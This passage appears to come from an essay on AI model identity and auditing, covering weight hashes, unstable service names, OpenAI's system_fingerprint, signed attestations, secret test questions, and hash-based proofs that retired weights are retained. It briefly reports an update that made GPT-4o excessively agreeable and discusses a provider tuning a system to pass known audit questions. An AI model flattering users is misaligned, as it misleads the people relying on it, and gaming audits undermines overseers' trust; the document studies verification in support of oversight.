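Glukhov argues that we can't settle a model's identity by its weights either, because many weight files compute the same function. Glukhov concludes that identity is a convention, and that anyone who calls two models the same should say which differences they are ignoring. Exact fingerprints are still just as useful, because comparing hashes means using the strictest convention, which suits someone who wants to know whether a file has changed.

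### Keeping an audit attached to its system

An audit describes a system as it was on a particular day. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that people who rely on the audit later must be able to tell whether they are using the same system, and call this referential security. For a remote service, the system includes more than the weights. Its answers can also depend on the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the filters that block harmful requests, the documents the model can search, and the software and hardware it runs on.

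A service often keeps its name when these parts change. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the model's name never changed, so researchers who had tested it shortly before couldn't know whether their results still applied.

Small details of a prompt can also change a model's answers. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When their experiments ran past midnight, the model's answers diverged on up to 37.6 percent of test questions it would otherwise have answered identically.

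Ristea and Mavroudis put the requirement in formal terms. Let i be the name of a service, c the circumstances of a request, such as its time and place, and r(i; c) the system that actually answers. The name is stable if

r(i; c) = s

for the same system s in all the circumstances where people rely on the audit. If the name isn't stable, the finding may be true of the system that the auditor tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the one they are using.

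Some of OpenAI's responses include an identifier more specific than the model's name, called system_fingerprint. According to OpenAI's documentation, it identifies the configuration that handled the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six model names, 11,600 times each, and recorded this value. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different values. The steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI describes as fixed, returned 37. Its most common value appeared in 18.8 percent of responses, so two responses chosen at random would match less than a fifth of the time.

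Differences in hardware or software could explain the variation, so these results don't show that OpenAI changed the weights. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the identifier depends on, and now marks it as deprecated. Because the identifier varies this much, an auditor can't use it to tell whether anything important has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two better ways to identify a system. One is for the provider to run it on protected hardware that signs each answer together with a statement of the weights and configuration. This would expose even a deliberate swap if the hardware is secure and the provider doesn't control the whole signing process. But it would be expensive, and outsiders can't do it without the provider's help.

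Alternatively, outsiders could keep sending test questions to the service and watch for changes in its answers. A provider who recognizes the questions could tune a new system to give the old answers, so the testers should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. If the answers to the public questions stay the same while those to the secret ones change, the provider may have adapted to the test.

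Signed statements can be too sensitive, because fixing a typo in the prompt changes the hash as much as replacing the model does. A statement covering the full Llama 3.2 prompt would change every day, because the prompt includes the date. Separate hashes for the weights, the prompt template and the filters would at least show which part had changed. If only the filters changed, a finding about what the weights can do might still hold, but the service's refusals would need to be tested again.

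### Proving that a retired model still exists

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A company that makes such a promise could publish each model's hash when it retires the model. If someone found a backup decades later, they could use the hash to check that it was intact. But the hash would remain public even if the company deleted every copy, and nobody could restore the weights from it. So a published hash doesn't show that the company has kept its promise.

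A proof of retention requires the company to answer a new question that it can answer only with the file. In a simple version, an auditor sees the weights W once, draws a list of random values r, computes

H(r ‖ W)

for each one, and keeps the list secret. Later, the auditor sends one of the values, and the company has to return the matching hash within a short time. Monthly checks for 30 years would need 360 values and hashes, which take up about 23 kilobytes.

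The random value r has to come before W, as in the auditor's precaution against colliding models. If the auditor asked for H(W ‖ r), the company could save the hash function's internal state after it processes W, delete W and still answer every question.

A hash tree lets a verifier check the file without a secret list. The company cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it publishes. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks, and the company returns each one with the hashes needed to connect it to the published hash. With 4,096-byte blocks, the 2-gigabyte weight file has about 488,000 blocks, and each needs 19 hashes to connect it to the published hash.

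If 1 percent of the blocks are missing, 459 random requests have a 99 percent chance of finding a gap. If only one block is missing, the chance is about 0.1 percent. The company can therefore add redundant data before it builds the tree. It can then repair small losses, and random checks will probably reveal any loss too large to repair. The answers expose parts of the weights, which is a problem if the model is secret, but cryptographers have designed proofs of retrievability that can be made to reveal nothing about the file.

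Such a proof doesn't show what the file contains, so a company could register and preserve a file of zeros. Someone with access to the model would have to confirm that the registered file is the one the company deployed, ideally while the model is still in use. The registered files should also include the tokenizer and the code, since the weights can't run without them. A correct answer shows only that the company had the file at that time, so the checks have to continue for as long as the promise lasts.

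If the training run repeats bit for bit and the deadline allows enough time, a company could delete the weights, retrain the model when a question arrives, and still answer correctly. The proof would then show that the company can produce the model, even though it no longer stores it.
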